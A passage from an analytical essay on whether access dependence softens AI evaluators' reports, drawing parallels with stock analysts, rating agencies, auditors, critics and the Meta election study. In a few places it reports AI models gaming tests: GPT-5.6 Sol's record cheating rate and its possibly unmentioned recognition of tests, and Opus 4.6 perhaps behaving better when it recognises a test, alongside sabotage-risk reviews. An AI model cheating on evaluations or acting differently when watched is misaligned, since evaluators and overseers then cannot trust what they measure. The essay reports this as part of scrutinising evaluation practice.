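However, METR's access might have grown just as fast if its reports had been gentler. Anthropic explained that more powerful models needed stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so METR was not the only organisation to benefit. Nobody has published a fair test, which would compare METR with an equally capable evaluator that wrote milder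 reports over the same period.

It is also hard to judge METR by its published criticism, because readers can't tell whether it left out harsher findings. If METR had a good sense of what Anthropic would tolerate and omitted anything worse, it could publish criticism and still keep its access after every report. The record would look the same if METR criticized Anthropic without fear of losing access and Anthropic tolerated it.

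METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it is to tell an evaluator's own judgement from a courtesy to the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that METR spent much of a brief summary reassuring readers about OpenAI, on the grounds that the company had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. Transformer contrasted this with Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without mentioning it, in which case its overt misbehaviour would be less reassuring. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, so a suspicious reader could take the reassurance as a courtesy. But METR also reported the model's record rate of cheating in the same summary, which counts against that reading.

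### Why agreement that risk was low does not settle it either

In four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR criticised the argument or the evidence but agreed that the overall risk was low. METR also called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. A critic could say that METR habitually objects to details while giving developers the conclusion they most want.

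METR may simply have been right. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's first sabotage report was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not expose. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. When it reviewed the later report on Opus 4.6, METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

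Public use without incident is useful evidence about common problems but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that five in a row cause none is about 99.5%. If the risk is 1 in 100, that chance is still about 95%. An evaluator could therefore understate the risk tenfold for years without events proving it wrong.

The table contains no verdict that the risk of catastrophe was high. A developer would have the most reason to punish an evaluator for such a verdict, since it could delay a launch or lead the government to intervene. METR has criticised a survey and disputed a threshold when it considered the models fairly safe, but nobody knows how either side would behave if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed.

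### How a case of retaliation could stay hidden

METR's list of publications does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic ever withdrawing access after a critical report. This is weak evidence that neither company ever did so, because METR's confidentiality rules would make such an event hard to report. Its staff are not allowed even to confirm that they lack access to a model.

Outsiders can infer little from the gaps in METR's list of published evaluation reports. The list includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, but not GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched between them. It includes no Anthropic model between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Both gaps could have innocent explanations. In the spring of 2026 METR was busy with the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied internal models. METR also reviewed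 several of Anthropic's risk reports during the longer gap, and some of its results appear only in developers' system cards. Nothing suggests that either company was punishing METR, but the list would look the same if OpenAI had refused to share GPT-5.5 because of an earlier report.

A developer could also retaliate by joining an exercise like METR's pilot and then making a silent exit, which METR could not disclose.

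An evaluator that lost its access might also choose to keep quiet. A public complaint would make it harder to repair the relationship, and other developers might worry that the evaluator would be indiscreet about them too. The evaluator would also have to tell its donors that it could no longer do some of the work they were paying for. It would probably speak out only if it had given up hope of regaining access, or if it thought publicity would force the developer to restore it.

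METR is better known and better funded than most evaluators, so its experience is a poor guide to what happens to others. A developer could drop a small evaluator after one harsh report, and few people would ask why.

### Gyges's argument that METR cannot check Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank supervisor has the government's authority and the bank cannot opt out, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. Gyges thought METR's staff would know that Anthropic could remove them if they did not "play nice". Anthropic could instead have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond the right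 to publish.

Gyges considered this the least serious objection. The most serious was that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

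Gyges also objected that METR, with about 35 employees, was far too small to watch a company of thousands. Gyges pointed out that the free tokens may be worth millions of dollars, and that some of METR's funding could be traced to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges conceded that METR seemed to have mostly ended that connection. METR's published donor list, which is incomplete, doesn't name Coefficient Giving.

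METR's record does not fit the idea that it softens its findings to keep its access. The May review was already public when Gyges wrote, and METR published the threshold verdict seven weeks later. An evaluator mainly concerned with staying on good terms with Anthropic would have been gentler both times, particularly in November, when it had just gained employee-like access.

Gyges's claim that METR cannot check Anthropic is better supported, because a check has to be able to stop something. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. METR published its review of the model's sabotage risk five weeks later and its review of the risk from automated research in May. The threshold verdict came out in November and concerned models that Anthropic already had in July. METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise its reports, but METR could not delay a launch or make Anthropic act on a threshold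 it had crossed, whereas a bank supervisor who found a serious breach could order the bank to fix it.

The evidence on staffing is mixed. Gyges joked that METR might not have enough people working on evaluations for a poker game, but METR's website names 25 technical staff, though not all of them work on evaluations. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the new team at Anthropic has six members, with office space, company hardware and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Six people with that much access can learn a lot about a few important questions, but they can't follow everything that happens in a company the size of Anthropic. The fifteen interviews behind the November assessment covered a tiny part of its staff.

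METR's record is less informative about the social ties. People who know each other well can argue fiercely about a survey and still share the assumption that the company is basically careful. Such an assumption may have influenced METR's agreement that the risk was low. That conclusion would be more credible if assessors outside METR's social circle reached it from the same evidence.

Cotra's essay on transparency came out nine days after Gyges's and reached a partly similar conclusion, though it was not a reply. Cotra saw value in outside groups aiming to verify companies' commitments and audit their compliance, but thought it premature to talk in those terms while the field lacks settled methods. On this view, an evaluator that Anthropic could never expel still could not certify that a model was safe. Gyges's remedy would give an auditor the power to act on its findings without making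 them any more certain.

### Data that could identify an effect

The three evaluation reports that METR wrote without company involvement are a poor test of whether its relationships with developers soften its findings. All three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's in many ways besides their developers' relationship with METR. If METR had been harsher about them, nobody could tell whether the reason was the lack of a relationship to protect or the models themselves.

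A better test would compare METR's reports on models from a single developer, some of which METR had tested with the developer's help and some without it, after release. Researchers could remove the names, ask experts to score how severe each report was from 0 to 10, and use a second evaluator that never had early access to allow for differences between the models. Suppose METR's reports averaged 4 when OpenAI was involved and 6 when it was not, while the second evaluator's reports on the same two groups of models averaged 4.5 and 5.5. The estimated effect of OpenAI's involvement would be

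(4 − 6) − (4.5 − 5.5) = −1

METR's reports were two points milder when OpenAI was involved. The second evaluator's scores suggest that one of those points came from differences between the models, which would leave one point as the effect of OpenAI's involvement.

A more favorable report does not necessarily mean that the evaluator softened its findings. A developer that helps an evaluator also gives it information, some of which may be reassuring for good reason. METR said that OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist for GPT-5 made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. A report written without those answers might have been harsher and less accurate.

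Developers could test whether early access changes evaluators' reports through the information it provides or through fear of losing it. They would give several evaluators the same access to the same model and promise half of them, chosen at random, early access for the next two years whatever they wrote. If that half wrote harsher reports than the rest, fear of losing access would be the most likely explanation.

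Such an experiment would need far more reports than any one evaluator produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation in the severity scores), researchers would need about 64 independent reports in each group. METR, for example, lists fifteen evaluation reports from three and a half years.

Retaliation might be easier to detect if developers published, for every launch, which evaluators they invited, how many days and tokens each received, and which of their requests were refused. Researchers could then see whether an evaluator's access shrank after a harsh report while other evaluators' access to the same developer's models did not. Developers already have most of this information, but so far they have published only a few of the testing times.

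## What stock analysts show about access, compared with the effect of fees

Researchers have much better data on stock analysts than on AI evaluators. An analyst at a brokerage firm follows several companies, forecasts their profits and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell their shares. Commercial databases hold hundreds of thousands of these forecasts. Several analysts usually cover the same company, and the company soon announces its actual profit, so researchers can compare the forecasts of an analyst who annoyed the managers with those of analysts who did not.

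Stock analysts depend on the companies they rate much as METR depends on OpenAI. Brokerages, not the companies, pay the analysts, and investment funds reward the brokerages by sending them trades. But a company's managers can take an analyst's calls or ignore them, and an analyst with good access can make better forecasts and introduce clients to executives.

A serious complication in this comparison is that many brokerages belong to investment banks, which earn fees by selling new shares for the companies their analysts cover. An analyst at such a bank might praise a company to help colleagues win its business, which is closer to fee dependence than to access dependence. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, measured these conflicts of interest using breakdowns of employers' revenue and found more favourable recommendations where the conflicts were larger. Evidence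 that analysts flatter companies therefore does not by itself show that they do it for access.

### Rewards for pleasing managers

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, reasoned that if managers help friendly analysts, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate. They compared each analyst's accuracy, relative to other analysts, before and after a recommendation. The study covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Relative accuracy improved significantly more for analysts who upgraded a company than for those who downgraded one.

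Nobody observed the managers giving or refusing information, so the difference could instead come from the analysts, who may follow a company more closely after upgrading it and lose interest after giving up on it. But the difference disappeared after October 2000, when a new rule restricted what managers could tell analysts in private. The rule gave analysts no obvious reason to change how hard they worked, so its timing favours the explanation that managers had been giving more information to analysts who rated their companies favourably.

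Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked for a flattering pattern in which an analyst's first forecast for the year was above the eventual profit and the last was at or below it. This pattern benefits executives, who often want to sell some of their own shares and can usually do so only after the company announces profits. High early forecasts support the share price, and slightly low final forecasts give the company a target it can beat. The main sample covered 7,871 analysts between January 1983 and June 2000, and 26% of the pairs of first and last forecasts had this pattern.

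They ranked the analysts covering each company by the error in their last forecast, with 1 as the best rank, and turned the rank into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

When 21 analysts cover a company, about the average in the sample, each place in the accuracy ranking is worth 5 points. After allowing for factors such as experience and forecast timing, analysts who followed the pleasing pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than those who did not, or a little more than one place. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the pattern went with 2.9 points of accuracy, compared with 0.4 points for a typical difference in experience with the company.

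The same analysts were more likely to keep their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as dismissed if they left the database for good or moved from a large brokerage to a small one, which happened to 15% of analysts in an average year. The chance of dismissal was about one percentage point lower for analysts who followed the pattern with half of the companies they covered than for those who did so with a quarter. A typical improvement in accuracy was associated with a larger drop, of 3.9 points.

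Ke and Yu also checked whether banking business could explain their results by comparing analysts at firms that regularly led share offerings with analysts at brokerages that had earned nothing from investment banking between 1980 and 2002. Analysts at the banks benefited no more from the pleasing pattern than the others did. This result is the best evidence in these studies that companies can reward analysts with access alone, although banking may still have motivated some analysts at the banks.

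It is less certain that the analysts were trying to please anyone. An analyst who believed a company's guidance, and lowered the forecast whenever managers hinted that profits would disappoint, could innocently produce the same pattern. One result counts somewhat against this explanation: the pattern brought a larger gain in accuracy at companies whose executives had recently sold a lot of shares, where managers had the most reason to want it. That result held when Ke and Yu divided companies into those with heavy executive selling and the rest, but became statistically insignificant when they used the exact amount of selling. They also could not tell whether an analyst who left the database had lost a job or found a better one outside the profession.

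### Who gets to ask a question

After announcing its profits, a company usually holds a conference call where analysts question its managers. Everyone hears the answers, but a turn to speak is valuable because the analyst can ask a question that fills a gap in what they already know. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded the company also lost access on the calls, relative to those who changed their recommendations in other ways.

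The calls Mayew studied took place between 2002 and 2005, after the rule on private disclosure. *Playing Favorites*, a later study of how companies manage their calls, describes what such favouritism can look like. Eleven analysts covered Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, but only a few with favourable recommendations took part in its April 2007 call. They joked with the chief executive and asked almost no difficult questions. One call is little evidence of how common this is.

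A transcript doesn't show which analysts tried to speak and couldn't. Some analysts with unfavourable recommendations may have had no questions or not wanted competitors to hear their doubts. Mayew's result is therefore good evidence that critics speak less on these calls, but somewhat weaker evidence that managers keep them from speaking.

Access can also help an analyst's career. *It's Showtime* (2015) followed analysts who lost their jobs when their brokerages closed, which any one analyst was unlikely to have caused. Those who had often asked the first questions on calls found new jobs faster. Skill was probably part of the reason, since investment funds hired such analysts too. But only brokerages seemed to value their connections to particular companies, and these analysts also showed larger strategic differences between their forecasts and their recommendations.

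### What analysts expect to lose

Analysts expect companies to retaliate for unfavorable recommendations. For *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent questionnaires to 3,341 analysts, received 365 replies and interviewed 18 of the respondents. They asked some of the analysts what would probably follow a recommendation well below the average of other analysts. The analysts considered losing access to the company's managers and gaining credibility with clients the most likely consequences. They considered lower pay and a smaller chance of promotion much less likely.

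Other analysts answered the same question about an unusually low profit forecast. They again ranked loss of access among the two most likely consequences, but considered none of the consequences likely. Managers apparently resent a bad overall verdict more than a low forecast. An AI evaluator may similarly face the most pressure over its conclusion on whether a model is safe, even though readers are more likely to notice a softened conclusion than a softened minor finding.

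In the interviews, one analyst said a company cancelled a planned tour to meet investors immediately after the analyst downgraded its stock. Another said that a company that cuts off an analyst will also skip the brokerage's conferences, and that clients "pay a boat load for that access". A third thought that most analysts cared more about what managers thought of them than about serving investors well, though this is one person's opinion of colleagues.

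Only about 11% of the analysts replied. Those with a grievance against a company may have been the most eager to reply, while others may have stayed silent for fear of offending someone, so it is hard to tell which way the low response rate affected the results.

Analysts get more from managers than help with making accurate forecasts. In *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell‐Side Analysts*, Soltes (2014) used the internal records of a large company listed on the New York Stock Exchange to study which analysts met its managers privately and when. Soltes concluded that these meetings were important to analysts for reasons other than news that would help them forecast the company's results. For example, an analyst interviewed by Brown and colleagues said that fund managers give much more attention to someone who has just spent half an hour with a company's executives. Being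 named in a system card may help an evaluator in a similar way. If so, studies that measure the value of access only by the accuracy of forecasts will underestimate it. However, Soltes had the records of only one company.

### What Regulation FD changed

Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure), issued by the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took effect on October 23, 2000. When a company intentionally gives important unpublished information to an analyst or to an investor who may trade on it, the company has to publish that information at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it has to publish it promptly.

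The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) mostly justifies the rule as fair to ordinary investors, who were trading against people with better information. But the SEC also worried that analysts might "feel pressured to report favorably about a company or otherwise slant their analysis" to keep their access. It cited reports that companies had excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings.

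Regulation FD created a natural experiment because it took effect on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any one company, and changed what managers could offer analysts. If friendly analysts had been getting private news, their advantage should have shrunk afterward, as it did in Chen and Matsumoto's data.

The experiment was flawed because the rule applied to American companies all at once, leaving no similar group without it for comparison, and took effect while technology shares were collapsing. Only about 20 of the 106 months in Chen and Matsumoto's sample came after the rule, so they could have missed a smaller effect that remained.

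Another reform came in 2003, when the ten largest securities firms settled with American regulators, who had accused them of using biased research to win banking business. Chen and Palmon found in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD* that analysts treated good and bad news more evenly after the two reforms, but it is hard to know how much each contributed. The settlement cannot explain Chen and Matsumoto's result, because their sample ended in June 2002.

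Regulation FD restricted what managers could say in private but still let them choose whom to talk to. They could give an analyst minor facts that meant little by themselves but completed a larger picture. *Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013), a review of the research, concluded that analysts were still getting such facts through private access. It also found that the rule had unintentionally reduced the information available about small and high-technology companies.

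Brown and colleagues surveyed analysts twelve years after the rule. More than half had direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company at least five times a year. The analysts rated private phone calls as the most useful kind of contact. One said an FBI profiler had spent four hours teaching analysts and fund managers to notice when executives were lying or uncomfortable. This training suggests that firms still valued the remaining private conversations.

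Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) surveyed companies' investor relations officers and found that they still controlled who could meet senior managers, and made private calls to analysts and investors after the public ones. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015), which drew on one company's records of every private meeting between investors and executives, showed that these meetings also continued. According to Bengtzen (2017), selected investors were spending billions of dollars on this kind of access. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2015) found that share prices moved more when an analyst changed a recommendation if the analyst's brokerage had hosted the company at its conferences. These brokerages also forecast the companies' profits more accurately.

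Some companies may also have broken Regulation FD. *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2016) examines trading around announcements that companies made to comply with the rule. About 20% of the unusual trading in the two hours around an announcement came in the hour before it, which suggests that some traders already knew the news. The SEC brought only ten enforcement actions in the rule's first seven years. The trading results concern traders, so they do not show that managers were leaking news to analysts in return for praise.

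The rule therefore seems to have reduced the most valuable thing managers could give friendly analysts without ending favouritism. Managers still decided whose questions to take on the public calls Mayew studied.

### When the assessed company pays

The best experiment on fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their original readings had been accurate.

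Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did, so nearly nine in ten violations went unreported. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants they inspected also reduced their pollution, presumably because the operators expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

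Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. It is harder to tell how much of it came from changing who paid the auditors, because the auditors were also protected from losing a client and knew that someone might check their work. The experiment also took away the plants' power to choose their auditors, which an AI developer keeps if it chooses its evaluator, even if it pays no fee.

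Bond ratings isolate the effect of fees better than stock research does. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

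The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that the bonds had simply become safer, since Moody's was rating the same ones. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that would bring it larger fees or that had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain. However, S&P chose when to change its business and might have revised its methods at about the same time. The higher ratings were also not necessarily less accurate, because S&P could have been too harsh before.

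### Why the effects cannot be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Subject | What the researchers measured | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' recommendations | Change in relative accuracy after an upgrade or downgrade | Larger gain after upgrades, but only before Regulation FD | Nobody observed managers giving information |
| Analysts' forecasts | Accuracy and job loss among analysts whose forecasts suited managers | About 6.5 points more accurate on a 100-point scale; lower risk of job loss | Analysts may not have intended to please |
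| Questions on earnings calls | Who asked a question | More likely with a favourable recommendation | Critics may not have tried to speak |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | False reports that plants had complied | About 80% less likely under the new system | Several reforms came at once |
| S&P bond ratings | Ratings before and after issuers began to pay | Rose to the level of Moody's | S&P chose when to change |

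The fee studies measured how assessors' reports changed, while the analyst studies mostly measured how companies treated analysts after favourable or unfavourable reports. The 80% from the fee studies and the 6.5 points from the analyst studies therefore don't show that fees do far more damage. The analyst results help estimate the chance of losing access and the harm from losing it, both of which are used in the earlier calculation of when an assessor gains by softening a report. They don't show how many analysts softened a report to avoid losing access.

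Fear of losing access can change many reports even when the actual penalty for criticism is small. Suppose 100 analysts have bad news about a company, 95 of them hide it for fear of losing access, and the managers mildly punish the other five. Researchers would find only five mild punishments, although fear had changed 95 reports. If all 100 had published the news and the managers had severely punished them, researchers would find a huge effect of criticism on access but no softening of reports. METR's continued access after its criticisms is hard to interpret for the same reason.

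The Gujarat figure is also large partly because the old audits contained so many false reports for the reform to remove. An 80% fall from such a high level of dishonesty is therefore weak evidence of how much a fee would distort the work of an evaluator with strict standards and a reputation to protect.

The evidence on fees is stronger than the evidence on access, mainly because of the random assignment in Gujarat and the rival ratings of the same bonds. There is good evidence that companies favour friendly analysts, and the survey shows that analysts know it. How far this softens their reports is much less certain. Xu's comparison of newspaper articles comes closer to an answer because it measured the wording itself, although friendship may explain some of the effect.

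### From analysts to AI evaluators

In some respects the pressure on AI evaluators is probably stronger than on stock analysts. An analyst without access can still make a reasonable forecast from the accounts that listed companies must publish, but an evaluator without access cannot test an unreleased model at all. Clients can also see which analysts were wrong when a company announces its profit each quarter. Estimates of catastrophic risk cannot be checked so quickly, so an evaluator that softens one is less likely to suffer for it.

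Analysts need managers more than evaluators need AI developers in other ways. Analysts' clients want introductions to executives, and Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) still list access to management among the services those clients value most. Donors to METR do not get meetings with OpenAI's chief executive in return. The surveyed analysts expected to gain credibility with clients by being negative, but an evaluator whose donors worry about AI may gain more from being negative.

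A company covered by 21 analysts can ignore one and still get plenty of coverage. A developer has far fewer well-known evaluators to choose from, so it loses more by dropping one.

It is less clear whether fame protects an assessor from pressure. Several analysts interviewed by Brown and colleagues thought that inexperienced analysts had the most to fear from losing access, because they were less able to do their own research. This fits the view that METR would risk less by offending a developer than a new evaluator would. But in Ke and Yu's data, the analysts whose forecasts suited managers were more experienced than average, worked for larger brokerages and were more likely to have appeared in a prominent ranking. Ke and Yu suggest that managers prefer to trade favours with analysts whom investors listen to. Likewise, a developer might gain most from a mild report by the evaluator that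 readers trust most.

Regulation FD would be hard to copy for AI models, because it reduced favouritism by requiring companies to tell everyone what they told a few. A developer can publish a benchmark score, but it cannot safely release a model that lacks safeguards to give every evaluator equal access. The SEC also exempted disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, and an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement is in a similar position.

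The evidence on fees needs the same caution. Gujarat's auditors took measurements that a technician could check by returning to the same chimney. An evaluator's judgement about a future model's behaviour is harder to check, and repeat tests would cover only part of it. S&P's position was closer to that of Apollo Research, which charges developers for its work, because S&P was a respected organisation making judgements about an uncertain future. Despite its reputation, its ratings rose when issuers began to pay. METR avoids this particular pressure by refusing fees, but nobody has compared paid and unpaid evaluators' reports on the same AI model, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie did with the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

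## Critics, product reviewers and academics who depend on company permission

The studies of analysts cover thousands of forecasts but almost never show a manager deciding to deny someone access. Other fields have fewer cases, but some are much better documented. Disney, Nvidia and Meta each controlled something that reviewers or researchers needed, without paying them for their conclusions.

### Disney and the Los Angeles Times

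Film studios show critics new films early so that newspapers can print reviews in time for the opening, and they arrange interviews with actors and directors. In autumn 2017 Disney stopped doing either for the Los Angeles Times. It was objecting to the newspaper's series about Disney's business dealings with Anaheim, the city where Disneyland is, not to its film reviews. Disney said the series disregarded "basic journalistic standards", according to CBS News.

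The Los Angeles Times told readers about the ban when it explained why its annual preview of holiday films would leave out Disney's, as Fortune (2017) reported. Four days later, on November 7, four critics' associations announced in a joint statement, the National Society of Film Critics' *Response to Disney blackout of L.A. Times* (2017), that they had voted to disqualify Disney's films from their year-end awards until it publicly rescinded the ban. The earliest awards vote was just over three weeks away, and Disney was seeking awards for five films, including *Coco* and *Thor: Ragnarok*. The critics admitted that it was extraordinary to penalise artists for a decision the artists had not made. But some artists supported the critics, including Ava DuVernay, whose film *A Wrinkle in Time* Disney was about to release.

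Disney gave way the same day. According to Flavorwire's *Four Film Critics’ Groups Unite to Disqualify Disney From Year-End Awards*, the company said it had restored access to screenings after "productive discussions" with the newspaper's new leadership about its concerns. The timing suggests that the critics' vote mattered, although Disney did not say so and many other people were criticizing it. Disney also did not say what the newspaper's leaders had told it. They may have conceded nothing, or Disney may have restored access because it got part of what it wanted.

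The critics lost their screenings because of work by colleagues in another department. An AI developer could likewise deny an evaluator's testing staff access to a model because it disliked the evaluator's testimony to legislators. An evaluator that wants to protect its access therefore has to worry about everything it publishes, not just its reports on that developer's models.

### Nvidia and Hardware Unboxed

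Makers of graphics cards send them to reviewers free, usually before they go on sale. The YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed focused on how fast the cards ran games with rasterisation, the standard way of turning a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. Nvidia was promoting ray tracing, which imitates the paths of light and can look more realistic but makes the card work harder.

In December 2020 an Nvidia public relations manager told the channel by email that the company would stop sending it Founders Edition cards, the versions Nvidia sells under its own name. The manager complained that the channel's reviews had focused "singularly" on rasterisation, and offered to revisit the decision if its editorial direction changed. According to a copy of the email on SweClockers, Nvidia expected the channel to get cards from other manufacturers that use its chips, so the ban would not have stopped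 the reviews.

Hardware Unboxed made the decision public on December 11. In *The ugly side of Nvidia*, Lal and Franco defended the channel on TechSpot, a website that publishes its reviews. They wrote that 99% of the games on Steam, a large online shop, used only rasterisation, so a review centred on ray tracing would have served few buyers. They also pointed out that Nvidia was still using the channel's praise to advertise another of its technologies. Nvidia objected to the channel's independence but still wanted the credibility it gave that praise.

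Other reviewers protested, including the popular channels Linus Tech Tips and Gamers Nexus. Gamers Nexus warned that viewers would now suspect any reviewer who covered ray tracing of doing so under pressure. The email therefore damaged the reputations even of reviewers who liked ray tracing and had never received a complaint from Nvidia.

Nvidia apologised and reversed the ban less than 48 hours after it became public. Lal and Franco were sure this would not have happened without the protests. They were business partners of the channel and therefore not neutral, but the speed of the reversal supports their claim. Nvidia might have reconsidered the email anyway, though it had little time to do so before the protests began.

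The email is unusually direct evidence because the manager linked the supply of cards to what the channel said about them. If Nvidia had simply sent no card for the next launch, it could have blamed limited stock, and Hardware Unboxed could have published only a suspicion.

### The study of Facebook and the 2020 election

Early in 2020, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) approached two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, about studying the platform's effect on that year's American election. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more. Meta would let the team change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram and then survey their political attitudes. No outsider could have run such a study at that scale without the company.

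The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had stronger terms than most AI evaluators. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only on legal, practical or privacy grounds. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid the costs of the research, but the academics took no money from the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the academics had full independence throughout.

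The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in the team's meetings, conducted 41 interviews with its members and read its drafts and emails. In a 2023 article in Science, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project should be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Wagner wrote that this "is not independent at all", in a passage quoted by Times Higher Education.

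Wagner explained the judgement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees so that they can see its raw data. This team refused, to avoid a financial tie, but that made them more dependent on Meta for access because its staff had to handle the data on individual users.

Meta also restricted what the academics could study. It would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation. For one paper they asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used such data and was already using some for another paper. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta's staff had been holding back information. Former employees had told Wagner that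 Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. This order was practical because experiments are quicker to analyse, but it also meant that the first headlines suited Meta. One experiment gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. On Facebook, they saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources than users of the ordinary feed, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

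Clegg presented the first four papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal Science both objected that this went beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics could protect the text of their papers, but they could not control how Meta described their work.

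A more serious problem, which emerged later, was that the paper on the newest-first feed did not mention 63 emergency changes Meta had made to Facebook's ordinary feed, the paper's basis for comparison. Meta made the changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a different set of Meta's data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

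The 68.8% increase means that the ordinary feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ordinary feed's number by 24%, it would have had about 78 without them, and Facebook's algorithm would have appeared to reduce untrustworthy posts by 22% instead of 41%. This calculation is rough, and the true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and the changes did not coincide exactly with the experiment.

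The researchers were measuring a product that Meta could alter during the study. Meta had an obvious reason for the changes apart from the study, and nothing in this sequence shows that it was trying to influence the results. The editors of *Science* later published a caveat to the paper, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An AI developer can similarly alter a model on its own servers while an evaluator is testing it, and the evaluator may not learn of the change unless the developer discloses it.

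### How the researchers replied

Andrew Guess, the lead author of two of the papers, called the studies "a successful model for collaboration" in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Neil Malhotra, another lead author, said the team had been independent and nobody could have done the work without Meta. Malhotra argued in an interview with Savchuk (2023), *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, that anyone who wants data held inside such companies must either wait for the law to change or give up the research.

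Malhotra and Wagner disagree less than it seems. Both thought the studies were sound and could not have been done without Meta's help. Malhotra compared them with having no study, while Wagner compared them with research in which a company could not decide who saw the data. Both comparisons are reasonable, but although Malhotra's is a reason to accept the terms once, it does not make them good terms for future studies.

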